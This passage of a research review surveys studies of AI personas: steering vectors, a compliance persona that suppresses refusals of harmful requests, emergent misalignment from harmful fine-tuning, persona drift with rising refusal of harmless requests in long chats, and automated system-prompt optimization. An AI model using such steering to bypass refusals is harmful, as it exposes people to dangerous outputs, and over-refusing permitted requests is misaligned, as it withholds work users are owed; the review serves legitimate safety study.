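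The replays are also slightly artificial because they kept the user's original messages, though a real user would have answered the capped model differently. None of the models was a frontier model when the study came out in January 2026, and none used step-by-step reasoning. Lu and colleagues also doubt that one straight direction captures everything about the assistant persona.

### Reading a trait before the reply

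The axis measures how far a model is from its default persona but doesn't identify which persona it has adopted. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to monitor and steer a model's character, are directions in its activations that correspond to particular traits. A trait's vector is the difference between the model's average activations when a prompt tells it to display the trait and when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait. Chen and colleagues found vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to invent facts, and in further analyses for optimism, impoliteness, apathy and humor.

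A model processes its whole prompt before it writes anything, so a developer can use a persona vector to measure a trait such as flattery in the activations at the prompt's last token. If the measurement is high, the developer can expect a flattering reply. This could help when a prompt's effect is hard to predict from its wording. For example, an instruction to be supportive might produce a chatbot that never disagrees with anyone.

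Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, turned this method into a tool for people designing emotional-support chatbots. They built vectors for eight pairs of opposing traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. To build the empathy vector, they used prompts that asked for compassion or detachment, and questions such as how to support a friend who has lost a job. The tool scored a user's system prompt from the activations at its final token and displayed the predicted personality before the first message.

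Participants misjudged the internal scores for 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyze. Karny and colleagues take this as evidence that people are poor at anticipating a chatbot's behavior. But the researchers compared the guesses with activations, so the result shows this only if the scores predict behavior. The display increased people's trust in the chatbot without changing how they revised their prompts, which is a concern for a safety tool.

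A reading at the end of the system prompt is also taken before the user sends any messages. If later messages shift a model's position as much as Lu and colleagues found, that reading could be badly out of date after ten turns with a distressed user, so a developer would need to repeat it before each reply.

### How a persona can switch off refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) examines how a persona might lead to a harmful answer. Earlier research had found a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse. Zhong and Li extracted a persona vector for compliance and studied how it interacts with this refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

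Researchers added the compliant vector at layer 20 and gave the models 313 harmful requests. They then repeated the test while removing the compliant direction from the activations at a single layer.

| Condition | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant vector added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Also removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Also removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
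| Also removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Also removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| A random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The recovery to 96.8% is the study's most striking figure but its least informative, because removal at layer 20 comes immediately after the vector is added and mostly undoes the steering. Removal at layer 18 fails because the vector has not yet been added. The result at layer 22 is better evidence, because the compliant signal has by then passed through two more layers. Removing it there still restores most refusals, while removing a random direction has no effect.

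Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes a decision to refuse, but the persona blocks it from reaching the output. They base this on the finding that adding the refusal direction at layer 14 didn't restore refusals, while adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised Llama's refusal rate to 65.5%. The design partly guarantees this result, because a persona vector added at layer 20 can't affect what earlier layers have already computed for the same token. A persona set by a prompt is present from the first layer, so it could change how the model evaluates a request as well as whether that evaluation affects the output.

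The models also didn't become reliably harmful when they lost the ability to refuse. With the compliant vector, Llama bypassed its refusal in 42.2% of cases and produced broken or incoherent text in 56.2%. Such strong steering may not reproduce the effect of a role prompt well, since a role prompt usually leaves a model fluent.

The compliant direction was nearly at right angles to the Assistant Axis in both models. A model could therefore become much more compliant while hardly moving along the axis, and a monitor that measured only this movement might miss the change. Capping is limited for the same reason, since it corrects movement in only one direction. Both models are small, and the best layer for restoring refusals differed between them.

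### When training fixes the shift in the weights

All these shifts came from text in the context or from steering that researchers applied while the model ran. Emergent misalignment from fine-tuning needs neither, because the shift is in the weights, so it carries over to new conversations.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, asked whether harmful fine-tuning creates a new persona or uses one the model already has. Before any such fine-tuning, Nadaf ran the same response through Qwen2.5-14B twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in activations reflected how the prompt described the speaker.

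Nadaf did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and sports, and reduced each set of differences to a small group of directions, called a subspace. The four subspaces overlapped about 657 times as much as random subspaces would. The model apparently represented a reckless speaker in much the same way whatever the subject.

He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations throughout training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time on questions unrelated to the training. With the subspace removed, the rate was 0.0%, and with a random subspace of the same size removed, it was 27.5%. Adding the subspace to the original model, with no fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

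Prompts and training seem to affect the same internal structure, at least in this model, because contrasting two system prompts was enough to find the directions that were later necessary for harmful training to cause misalignment. The subspace overlapped considerably with the Assistant Axis, but removing only the part outside the axis prevented misalignment just as well.

The timing of the removal made a large difference. When Nadaf removed the subspace after training, while the model wrote its answers, misalignment fell by only about 36%. Editing the finished weights didn't work either. After one such edit, the original amount of steering still made misaligned answers more likely, and about 97% of the pattern had re-formed inside the subspace he had tried to clear.

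Prevention during training is hard to interpret because the model also failed to learn the bad advice it was being trained to give. Its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. The intervention may have removed something specific to misalignment, or the ability to represent a bad character at all. The experiments used one model and one fine-tuning method. Nadaf didn't test the model as it was before post-training, so the subspace may come from either pretraining or post-training.

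An operator whose chatbot has started giving reckless advice can test whether the cause is in the text it was given or in its weights by starting a new conversation with no system prompt or saved notes. If the recklessness continues, the cause is probably in the weights, and no change to the prompt will remove it at its source. If it stops, the earlier text was probably sustaining it, though this conclusion is less certain because fine-tuning can also leave a shift that appears only when a particular kind of prompt triggers it.

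## How assigned personas hold up over long conversations

A role assigned in a prompt can weaken even while the instruction stays in the context, because other text accumulates around it. For example, an operator who sets up a Socratic tutor wants it to keep asking questions after a hundred replies, but by then the instruction is a tiny part of the text the model reads.

### Two chatbots in conversation

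In the early study *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave two chatbots different system prompts, let them talk to each other and tested whether they still followed those prompts. LLaMA-2-70B, then a leading open model, drifted markedly from its system prompt within eight rounds.

They traced part of the drift to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token influences the next one. The tokens' shares of attention add up to 1, so the system prompt's share tends to shrink as the conversation grows. Their remedy, split-softmax, raises that share while the model writes and needs no retraining. If the prompt's tokens together have a share π, the method changes it to πᵏ, with k between 0 and 1, and scales down the rest. With k = 0.5, a 4% share becomes 20%.

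Self-chats are cheap to run, but they can add drift that has little to do with conversation length. A chat model's input labels its own messages differently from the other speaker's. When two models share a transcript, each message therefore needs a different label for each model, and a careless setup can mix up the labels. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) compared an ordinary labeled transcript with one relabeled for each model so that it always showed which messages were the model's own.

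The researchers ran 50 personas through three conversations each and asked the same questions about the persona's concerns, emotions and motivation before and during each conversation. They measured drift as the distance in meaning between the early and later answers. Relabeling reduced drift significantly in eight of nine comparisons across three models. It also reduced "echoing", in which a model takes over its partner's role, as when a client starts giving the advisor's advice. Human annotators found echoing in 9% to 82% of conversations with the ordinary transcript, depending on the pair of models, and in none with relabeling, although an automated judge still flagged 3% to 24% of the relabeled conversations.

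Some of the drift in self-chats may therefore come from a model losing track of which speaker it is. This is a reason to look for evidence from conversations in which only one side is a model, though it doesn't make Li and colleagues' result an artifact.

### Do larger models drift more?

Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents*, also used self-chats. Pairs of identical models discussed 36 personal themes, such as friendship, regret and death, borrowed from a psychology experiment on how strangers become close. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the models filled in 14 questionnaires with 40 scales in total. Choi and colleagues counted a scale as stable if statistical tests found no significant change.

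| Model | Stable scales out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 19 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 23 |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 405B | 7 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 |
| Qwen2 72B | 16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 5 |

In each open family, the smallest model was the most stable, and Choi and colleagues concluded that larger models drift more. Their transcripts suggest why. Small models often replied that they were an AI and had no childhood to remember or regrets to express, and a model that keeps denying that it has a personality will look very stable on a personality questionnaire. Larger models invented memories and feelings, which stayed in the context for later answers to build on.

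These models also had no assigned persona. In a second experiment, Choi and colleagues assigned personas to GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.1 405B. In LLaMA, 16 scales stayed stable with outgoing, goal-oriented personas and 10 with emotionally sensitive ones, up from 7 without a persona. In GPT-4o, 2 and 6 scales stayed stable, compared with 5 without a persona. Assigning a persona seems to have made LLaMA more stable but done little for GPT-4o. The finding about size therefore applies to models without an assigned persona, and is little evidence of how well a large model maintains an assigned one.

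### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, avoided the problems of self-chat by writing the user's side of the conversation in advance. They tested seven models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama-Nemotron and Gemini families. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt, the office manager Michael Scott and the spaceship computer HAL 9000. Throughout each conversation, the system prompt contained the character's description and an instruction never to break character.

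Each model answered 102 user messages in each of two kinds of conversation. In a persona-directed conversation, an interviewer asked about the character's life, such as their favorite book or proudest achievement. In a goal-oriented conversation, the messages were real requests people had sent to chatbots, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or a plan for a four-day trip to Lyon. The researchers ran every conversation twice, with the messages in a different order each time.

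A long conversation by itself gives only one reply at each point, and that reply depends on the question that happens to come up. To get a fairer measurement, Luz de Araujo and colleagues cut each conversation at ten evenly spaced points, from no history at all to the full 102 rounds. They then put the same benchmark questions to the model after each cut, always in a separate branch. The score after k rounds is

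M(k) = (1/|D|) Σ s(f(p, h(k), x))

Here p is the persona prompt, h(k) is the first k rounds, x is a question from the benchmark D, f is the model's answer and s is that answer's score. Only h(k) differs between cuts, so the history must cause any systematic change in M. The benchmarks included 44 personality questions, 129 to 272 questions about each character's past and expertise, 310 general instructions and 450 safe and unsafe requests. A test of a sustained policy should use unrelated inputs, and this design does. The persona prompt is always present, so the design doesn't test what happens without it.

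The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, but much earlier when users wanted something done.

| Measure | Interview about the character | Ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Character ratings of replies in the conversation | Below the start only in the final rounds | Below the start from round 7, with no recovery |
| Answers to questions about the character | Worse after every cut | Worse after every cut |
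| Refusals of unsafe requests | More frequent | More frequent |
| Refusals of safe requests | More frequent | Less frequent |

As the characters faded, the models' personality scores moved away from the characters' known traits and toward the scores of the same models without a persona prompt. Luz de Araujo and colleagues also used a program to find word combinations that distinguish answers given with a persona from answers given without one. For Gemini playing Gaston, the boastful hunter from *Beauty and the Beast*, "Gaston" with "fights" marked the persona's answers, while "as an AI" marked those without a persona. After the full conversations, the program found 41% fewer distinguishing combinations than at the start (95% confidence interval 36.5% to 45.7%).

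The longest conversations ranged from 60,000 to 110,000 tokens, within the limit of every model, since each could read at least 131,000. Length alone doesn't explain why the personas faded, because the difference between the two kinds of conversation remained when the researchers compared them at equal numbers of tokens. If the models had simply given the persona prompt less attention as the text grew, the personas should have faded at the same rate in interviews and recipe requests.

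The content of the replies explains this better. When a model playing Gaston gives a recipe, the default assistant might have written nine tenths of it. If the model treats its own replies as evidence about who is speaking, a hundred such answers suggest that the speaker is an assistant, while an answer about Gaston's childhood suggests that it is Gaston.

In the interviews, though, the effect of in-character replies didn't accumulate as neatly as the mixture formula implies. By that formula, a hundred such replies should have made the character nearly impossible to dislodge, yet the models got worse at answering questions about it. They may give old text less weight than recent text, or their replies may have become blander as the interview went on and so supplied less evidence of the character.

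Larger models kept their characters better. Luz de Araujo and colleagues sorted the models into three size classes and estimated how the change from the first to the last round depended on size. Each step up in size offset the decline by an estimated 13.8 points in the ratings of the conversation (95% interval 5.4 to 22.2) and by 17.9 points on questions about the character (12.9 to 23.0). Choi and colleagues concluded the opposite, but both can be right, because a more capable model may be better at following a long character description and also more inclined to invent a self when it has none. Even so, the decline remained significant in Gemini 2.5 Flash, the strongest model in the study, which Google has since replaced.

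The fading also made models refuse more harmful requests. At the start, models with a persona answered more of these requests than the same models without one, but over the conversation they came to refuse about as often. Playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B gave an in-character answer to a question about hurting someone when it had no conversation history, but refused the same question after 102 rounds of interview. It also began to refuse harmless requests. Playing Mary Sibley, a witch from a television drama, it first helped to stage a massacre for a TV show and later refused. An operator who checks a persona only on the first message therefore won't see that the model later plays it less convincingly and refuses more requests, including some harmless ones.

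Most of these scores came from another model acting as judge, and its agreement with a human rater varied. Kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement, was 0.96 for refusals, 0.44 for questions about the character, and 0.12 for the quality of answers to general instructions. The paper's finding that personas make models worse at general instructions is therefore less certain than its findings on safety, although models with personas also did worse in most rounds on a separate benchmark scored by a program.

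### Why drift can level off

Dongre and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that drift stays within bounds. Their measure of the gap between a model's next-token probabilities, q, and GPT-4.1's, p, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y))

The sum runs over possible tokens y, and D is zero only if the two models agree completely. They then described how the gap changes from one turn to the next:

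D(t+1) = D(t) + g(D(t)) + η(t) − δ(t)

The function g is the model's systematic tendency to drift or recover, η is random variation of limited size, and δ is the effect of a reminder. The gap levels off if g is positive when the gap is small and negative when it is large.

Suppose the gap D grows by g(D) = 0.3 × (6 − D) each turn. Starting from zero, it reaches 1.8 after one turn, 3.1 after two and 3.9 after three, and it approaches 6 without passing it. A reminder that reduces the gap by 0.3 every turn lowers this limit from 6 to 5. A single reminder is much weaker because each later turn undoes 30% of its remaining effect. If it reduces the gap by 1 at turn 4, only about a third of that reduction remains at turn 7.

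This picture is sensible, but the model assumes the recovery it is meant to explain. Dongre and colleagues suggest reliance on important parts of the context as a reason for recovery, but they did not measure that reliance. Their general bound on the gap also fails when reminders are stronger than the random variation, because the bound on the distance from the final level eventually becomes negative, and a distance can't be negative.

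The reminders did help in the simulated customer conversations. OpenAI's o1 rated each message from 1 to 5 on how well it fitted the customer's profile and goal.

| Model playing the customer | Average gap | Gap with reminders | Judge's score | Score with reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

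With reminders, the gap shrank by 6% to 12% and the judge's scores rose by 16% to 27%, but no model's average reached 3.5 out of 5. Some models drifted again after a reminder, consistent with the example. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain because the paper includes a second set of results, in which the same Llama models score above 4 before any reminder, and doesn't explain the difference.

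The evidence that something pulls a drifting model back is weaker. It rests on the downward slope of the fitted line, but random fluctuation would also produce one. If the gap D(t) only fluctuated around a constant c, its expected change would be c − D(t), which has a slope of −1. The fitted slopes were close to the −1 expected from noise alone, at −1.05 for Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, −1.01 for the same model with them, and −0.96 for GPT-4.1 without reminders.

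The slope for Llama 3.1 8B with reminders was −2.44. Each turn multiplies a deviation from the fitted level by 1 plus the slope, so here the deviation would change sign and grow by 44% every turn, without ever settling. The fall in this model's estimated level is therefore poor evidence that reminders changed a stable level. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level rose from 14.8 to 15.7. A handful of turns is probably too few to fit either model's level reliably. The averages in the table are more direct evidence, and they move in the same direction for all three models.

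A persona can both fade and level off, because it can only fade until it reaches the default assistant. If each round closes 3% of the remaining distance, the model has moved 22% of the way to the default after 8 rounds, which is easy to miss in noisy scores. After 100 rounds, it has moved 95% of the way and hardly changes any more. An eight-round study would therefore report stability while a hundred-round study would report decay, even though both had measured the same process correctly.

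A lost persona was also much easier to detect in the measurement by Luz de Araujo and colleagues, because they compared each model with itself, with and without the persona. In the other measurement, the gap was already large because Llama and GPT-4.1 are different models, so a customer who forgets half of her goal might add only a little to it.

The topic of conversation seems to determine whether a model moves back toward its default persona, as Gaston does, or away from it, as ordinary assistants did when Lu and colleagues measured persona drift in models' activations. That drift came mainly from emotional and philosophical conversations, while practical requests kept the models near the assistant. Recipe requests are practical too, so they bring Gaston back toward the assistant. Longer conversations give either change more time to happen.

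### Where conversations between models end up

When two models talk without a human, no one introduces new requests, and each model's habits feed back into the conversation. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) studies how these conversations develop. An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from different starting points and return to after a small disturbance, like a marble settling at the bottom of a bowl.

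Pairs of models held 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including zoos, school uniforms and the death penalty. Their system prompts said that they believed in opposite sides. Seven models debated copies of themselves, and there were 17 pairings of different models. Claude Opus 4.5 took part only in ten-turn debates with itself.

The researchers used software to convert every message into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then subtracted the average for each topic so that a message about zoos wouldn't look distinctive just because it mentioned animals. Debates between two copies of the same model began in much the same place for every model, then separated by model. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar regions, and so did conversations in which neither copy had a side to defend, so the assigned roles evidently didn't create the pattern.

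To measure how distinct these end regions are, Ko and Geiping compared each model with its nearest rival:

S(A) = average squared distance between A's endpoints and the nearest rival's ÷ average squared distance of A's endpoints from their own center

The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nvidia's Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash. Ko and Geiping take a score above 1 as a sign of separation, but the score can't fall below 1, because the average squared distance between two groups of points always equals the first group's own spread plus the second group's average squared distance from the first group's center. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2. Gemini Flash is clearly above 2, Qwen 3.5 and Claude Haiku are modestly above it, and GPT-4o mini is barely above it. Grok 4.1, Nemotron, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Opus score below 2, mainly because Gemini Flash's tight cluster lies inside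 or near their much wider ones.

A different test gives better support for the idea of an attractor. Ko and Geiping measured whether endpoints cluster more by model or by topic, on a scale from −1 to 1. Grouping by model scored 0.07 and grouping by topic scored −0.03. Both differed significantly from chance, but 0.07 indicates only weak clustering. For five of the eight models, debates on different topics were also further apart at the end than at the beginning, whereas an attractor would bring them closer together. "Recognizable habits that grow stronger" may describe these results better than "attractor" does.

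### Unequal influence

When different models debated, they usually moved toward each other, and some moved much further than others. Ko and Geiping drew a line from the point where model A ends when it debates itself, s(A), to the corresponding point for its partner, s(B). They then measured how far along that line A ended up in their joint debate, at point m:

α = (m − s(A)) · (s(B) − s(A)) / |s(B) − s(A)|²

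A value of 0 means the model ended at its usual position, and a value of 1 means it moved all the way to its partner's.

| Model | Average movement toward the partner (α) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.67 |
| Nemotron | 0.59 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.54 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.44 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.36 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.27 |

On average, the partners ended 24% closer together than they did when each debated itself. The two GPT models came 68% closer, while Grok and Gemini Flash moved apart by 1%. GPT-4.1 nano's top ranking is based only on debates with GPT-4o mini, so it may not be unusually easy to influence.

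Some of this movement could be chance. If a model debated itself a second time, it would end somewhere slightly different, and on average the formula would count that difference as movement toward any other model. This bias is largest for models whose endpoints vary a lot between runs. It is unlikely to explain why Gemini Flash moved much further toward Claude Haiku than Haiku moved toward it (a difference in α of 0.48), because Flash's endpoints varied least of all.

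In the transcripts, Claude Haiku tends to comment on the conversation itself. In a debate about banning cell phones in schools, it kept asking whether the two models had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite began to analyze the conversation in the same way. In a debate about school uniforms, GPT-4o mini and Gemini Flash Lite praised each other's thoughtfulness until they were saying little about uniforms. In a team of agents with assigned personas, one agent can therefore change another's manner as well as its opinions.

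### Claude talking to Claude

Anthropic described the best-known end state in 2025, when it let copies of Claude Opus 4 talk to each other. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, more than 90% of the conversations moved from philosophical exploration to mutual gratitude and then to messages made mostly of symbols, with a tiny vocabulary. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor. It also tested conversations in which Claude had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these reached the same state within 50 turns, so a task or role evidently kept most conversations, but not all, from reaching it in that time.

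One proposed explanation is that each copy responds to its partner's warmth with slightly more warmth. A tendency that grew by 10% with every message would be about 17 times as strong after 30 messages, while one that shrank by 10% would fall to about 4% of its original strength. A small difference in how a model responds to warmth could therefore determine whether a conversation stays normal or ends in bliss. A human user would usually interrupt the process by asking for something else. The explanation is plausible, but it would fit almost any trait that happened to grow, and nobody has measured how much the warmth changes with each message.

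### Do the end states resemble a person?

According to the persona selection view, a model continues its text as some plausible speaker would. The early stages of these conversations fit that view well, because people who debate politely also concede points, look for common ground and thank each other. In Ko and Geiping's debates, a judge's score for agreement rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last ones, and the share of rebuttals fell from 16% to 6%.

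The late stages fit much less well. For the GPT, Gemini and Nemotron models, word-for-word overlap between consecutive turns settled between 0.67 and 0.85, where 1 would mean identical text. Nemotron kept repeating one slogan. Claude Opus 4.5 ended one conversation with messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." People are unlikely to debate New Year's resolutions or violent video games that way. Repetition isn't inevitable, since overlap was only about 0.2 for Grok and Claude.

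The setup is partly responsible for the loops. Two people who have run out of things to say will end the conversation, but the software kept prompting these models for another message until they had completed their turns. Claude Haiku often used phrases that people use to end a conversation, and its partners started using them too. A polite speaker might keep saying thank you if nobody were allowed to leave, which could explain how the loops start. Once a transcript contains ten nearly identical messages, the model can produce the eleventh by copying the pattern and no longer needs to represent a believable speaker.

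A persona can give way to a stable pattern of behavior that doesn't belong to any character. For an operator, this failure differs from a return to the default assistant, which would at least still answer questions.

### The Waluigi hypothesis

Another theory predicts that a persona will turn into its opposite. A 2023 online essay, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, named this after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. It proposes that prompting or training a model to be a certain character also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. A follow-up essay, *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, separates this claim from a stronger conjecture that the opposite characters are attractors, meaning that they tend to last once they appear.

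There are three reasons to expect the weaker effect. Stories with a hero usually also have a villain. A rule against discussing a subject suggests that someone has been discussing it. And once a text has described a complicated character, describing its opposite takes only one more step. A comment on the original essay applied this reasoning to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose hidden instructions told it not to disagree with users. The commenter argued that a character who needs such a rule probably resents it.

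The argument that a villainous persona is an attractor is that a villain can pretend to be nice, but a truly nice character never acts like a villain. Polite replies could therefore come from either character, so they never rule out the villain, but a single cruel reply permanently rules out the nice character. Since the model could switch from nice to cruel but never back, it would end up cruel if the conversation went on long enough.

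Another commenter doubted that this would hold for an ideal predictor, and a simple calculation supports the doubt. If a polite speaker has a 10% chance of being a villain in disguise, and such a villain is polite in 90% of replies, each polite reply is slight evidence against a hidden villain. After 20 polite replies, the chance of a hidden villain has dropped from 10% to about 1.3%. Under these assumptions, the villain can appear in at most 10% of conversations, however long they last.

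Real models aren't ideal predictors, so the measurements matter more. Luz de Araujo and colleagues' characters moved toward the model's ordinary behavior and increasingly refused harmful requests. But several of the characters were villains, such as a murderous computer, whose opposite would be safe and helpful, like the default assistant. We therefore can't use these cases to determine whether a character flipped to its opposite or moved toward the default. The published averages could also hide a few characters that flipped.

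In Ko and Geiping's debates, models rated their own stance after each turn, and GPT models that started out opposed to a proposal became more supportive of it. This is the only apparent reversal in the debates. If personas generally turned into their opposites, GPT models assigned to support a proposal should have turned against it, but they only moved toward neutral. Gemini and Qwen softened on both sides, and Grok stayed strongly supportive. GPT's shift looks more like a model giving in to its partner or returning to opinions it already leaned toward. The Claude conversations don't support the idea that personas reverse either, since a friendly assistant that becomes ecstatically grateful has exaggerated its character.

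In Lu and colleagues' experiment, Qwen, playing an insider-trading broker, sometimes began to refuse unethical requests after a series of ordinary explanations. This counts against the attractor conjecture, according to which a model playing a villain cannot turn back into a well-behaved character.

None of this rules out the weaker claim that the right prompt can easily bring out a persona's opposite, and these studies weren't designed to test either claim. A fair test would assign matched characters, such as a kind nurse and a cruel one, hold the same long, neutral conversations with both, and count the switches in each direction. More switches from kind to cruel would support the attractor conjecture, while more from cruel to kind would support a pull toward the default assistant.

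## System prompts written or optimized to change behavior across a whole task

An operator who wants an agent to behave differently for a whole task usually puts the instruction in the system prompt, because the harness sends that text with every request. Choosing the instruction is hard because nobody can tell from the wording alone whether it will help. For example, an instruction to double-check every source may help a research agent with one question and make it run out of time on the next.

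System prompt optimization is an automated search for better wording. Software tests several candidate prompts by running the agent with each one on a set of tasks and scoring each run. A language model then reads the transcripts, looks for what went wrong and writes revised prompts. The software keeps the most promising prompts and repeats the cycle until its budget runs out.

### Scoring whole runs

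The search looks for the prompt p with the highest expected score:

J(p) = Σ D(x) Σ P(τ | p, x) · S(x, τ)

The outer sum runs over tasks x, and D(x) is how often each task comes up. The inner sum runs over trajectories τ, each of which is everything the agent reads, writes and does in one run. P(τ | p, x) is the probability of that trajectory when the agent works on task x with prompt p, and S is the score for that run.

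By contrast, a search for a prompt that produces one target string y maximizes P(y | p, x₀) for a single starting text x₀, and it can stop once the string appears. J isn't tied to any particular text. Two runs can both get the maximum score without sharing a sentence, and a prompt that succeeds once but usually fails gets a low score.

Suppose a search has three candidate prompts and runs the agent once with each on the same five tasks. The scores here are invented:

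| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Best run | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.58 |

Prompt A has the best single run and the worst average. Prompt B never scores above 0.7, but it wins.

Five runs are too few to be sure of that ranking. On average, B leads C by 0.04 (standard error 0.14) and A by 0.22 (standard error 0.17). A search that compares dozens of prompts this way will sometimes choose one that scored well by luck, so researchers measure the final gain on tasks that the search didn't use.

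Like the earlier definition of a sustained policy, J averages a score over many inputs. But that definition scores every turn, while S often depends only on the final answer, so an agent could behave erratically for forty steps and still receive a full score if its answer is right.

### Learning from transcripts

In Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, the search starts from a pool that contains only the original prompt, and each cycle goes as follows:

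1. The software picks a prompt from the pool and runs the agent with it on a few training tasks.
2. It collects the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message from a program that failed to compile.
3. A language model reads this material and rewrites the prompt. If the agent has several parts with separate prompts, it rewrites one part's prompt at a time.
4. The software runs the new prompt on the same tasks. If the average score rises, the prompt joins the pool and the software scores it on a separate validation set.

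When the budget runs out, the search returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set.

A search that always revises the current best prompt tends to get stuck, so GEPA also keeps prompts that lead on at least one validation task. In the example above, A leads on task 1, C on task 4 and B on the other three. All three would stay in the pool, and the search would pick B for revision 60% of the time and A and C 20% each. A is a poor prompt overall, but it may contain something useful for tasks like task 1. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompt, compared with 6.1 points for always revising the best one.

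The revised prompts are often much more detailed than the originals. One agent answered questions that required two searches, and its original prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. The optimized prompt told the agent to use the second search to look for what was missing, because the first usually covers only one of the things in the question. For example, if the first search found the population of a small parish but the question was about the wider region, the agent should search for the region.

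GEPA raised the average score across six benchmarks from 45.2 to 54.9 for Qwen3 8B and from 53.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4.1 Mini. The benchmarks covered questions like these, fact-checking, mathematics, instruction following and privacy. Reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, raised Qwen3 8B only to 48.9, although it used about six times as many runs. It did better than GEPA on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. GEPA's gain there was 4.7 points, which is between one and two problems and therefore weak evidence of improvement.

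### Optimizing the prompt writer

A person normally writes the instructions for the model that rewrites prompts, and those instructions don't change. Tao, Wu and Wong (2026), in *SePO*, optimize them too. During what they call pre-training, a "prompt agent" rewrites its own system prompt, and each new version is scored by how much its revisions improve other agents' accuracy on a mixture of tasks. During fine-tuning, the prompt agent uses the best version, without changing it further, to rewrite the prompt of an agent for one particular task.

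Both stages keep an archive of earlier prompts and choose which ones to revise, favoring those that score well and have produced few revisions. A prompt that has produced three revisions gets 43% less weight than an equally good one that has produced none. Replacing the archive with a chain that always revised the latest prompt lowered scores by 3.7 points on average.

With DeepSeek-V3.2 doing the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro writing the prompts, accuracy averaged 76.4% across five benchmarks, compared with 71.9% for a hand-written prompt that told the model to think step by step. The gains ranged from 1.7 points on graduate-level science questions to 6.7 on AIME 2025. Self-rewriting accounted for about a third of the average improvement. When Tao and colleagues skipped it and used a hand-written prompt agent, the average was 74.9%.

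### Revising the prompt during a run

GEPA and SePO finish their search before anyone uses the agent. *SCOPE* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) changes the prompt while the agent is working. The researchers had found more than 70 cases in which an agent misused a tool even though the error message listed the valid options.

Whenever the agent hits an error or completes part of its task, one model writes two candidate guidelines based on the transcript and another picks the better one. A classifier then decides whether the guideline applies only to the current task or is general enough to keep for later ones. The harness adds the guideline to the prompt, and the agent continues with the updated prompt. To stop the list from growing indefinitely, another model merges similar guidelines and resolves contradictions. Even without an error, an agent that found baseball statistics only under "walks"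 might get a guideline to try synonyms such as "base on balls".

| Benchmark | Original prompt | SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 14.2% | 38.6% |
| GAIA (165 tasks that require several tools) | 32.7% | 57.0% |
| DeepSearch (research across several documents) | 14.0% | 32.0% |

The method develops two prompts in parallel, one favoring efficiency and one thoroughness. These figures count a task as solved if either prompt solves it, but a real user would get two answers and might not know which was right. Separately, the two prompts solved 44.9% and 46.1% of GAIA tasks, so about half of the apparent gain comes from having both. The other half is still a large improvement for a method that doesn't change the model's weights.

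### What the optimized prompts changed

One prompt improved performance on many problems that were not used in the search, in runs that could take more than thirty steps. These results show that a system prompt can change how an agent works for an entire task, not just elicit a single output.

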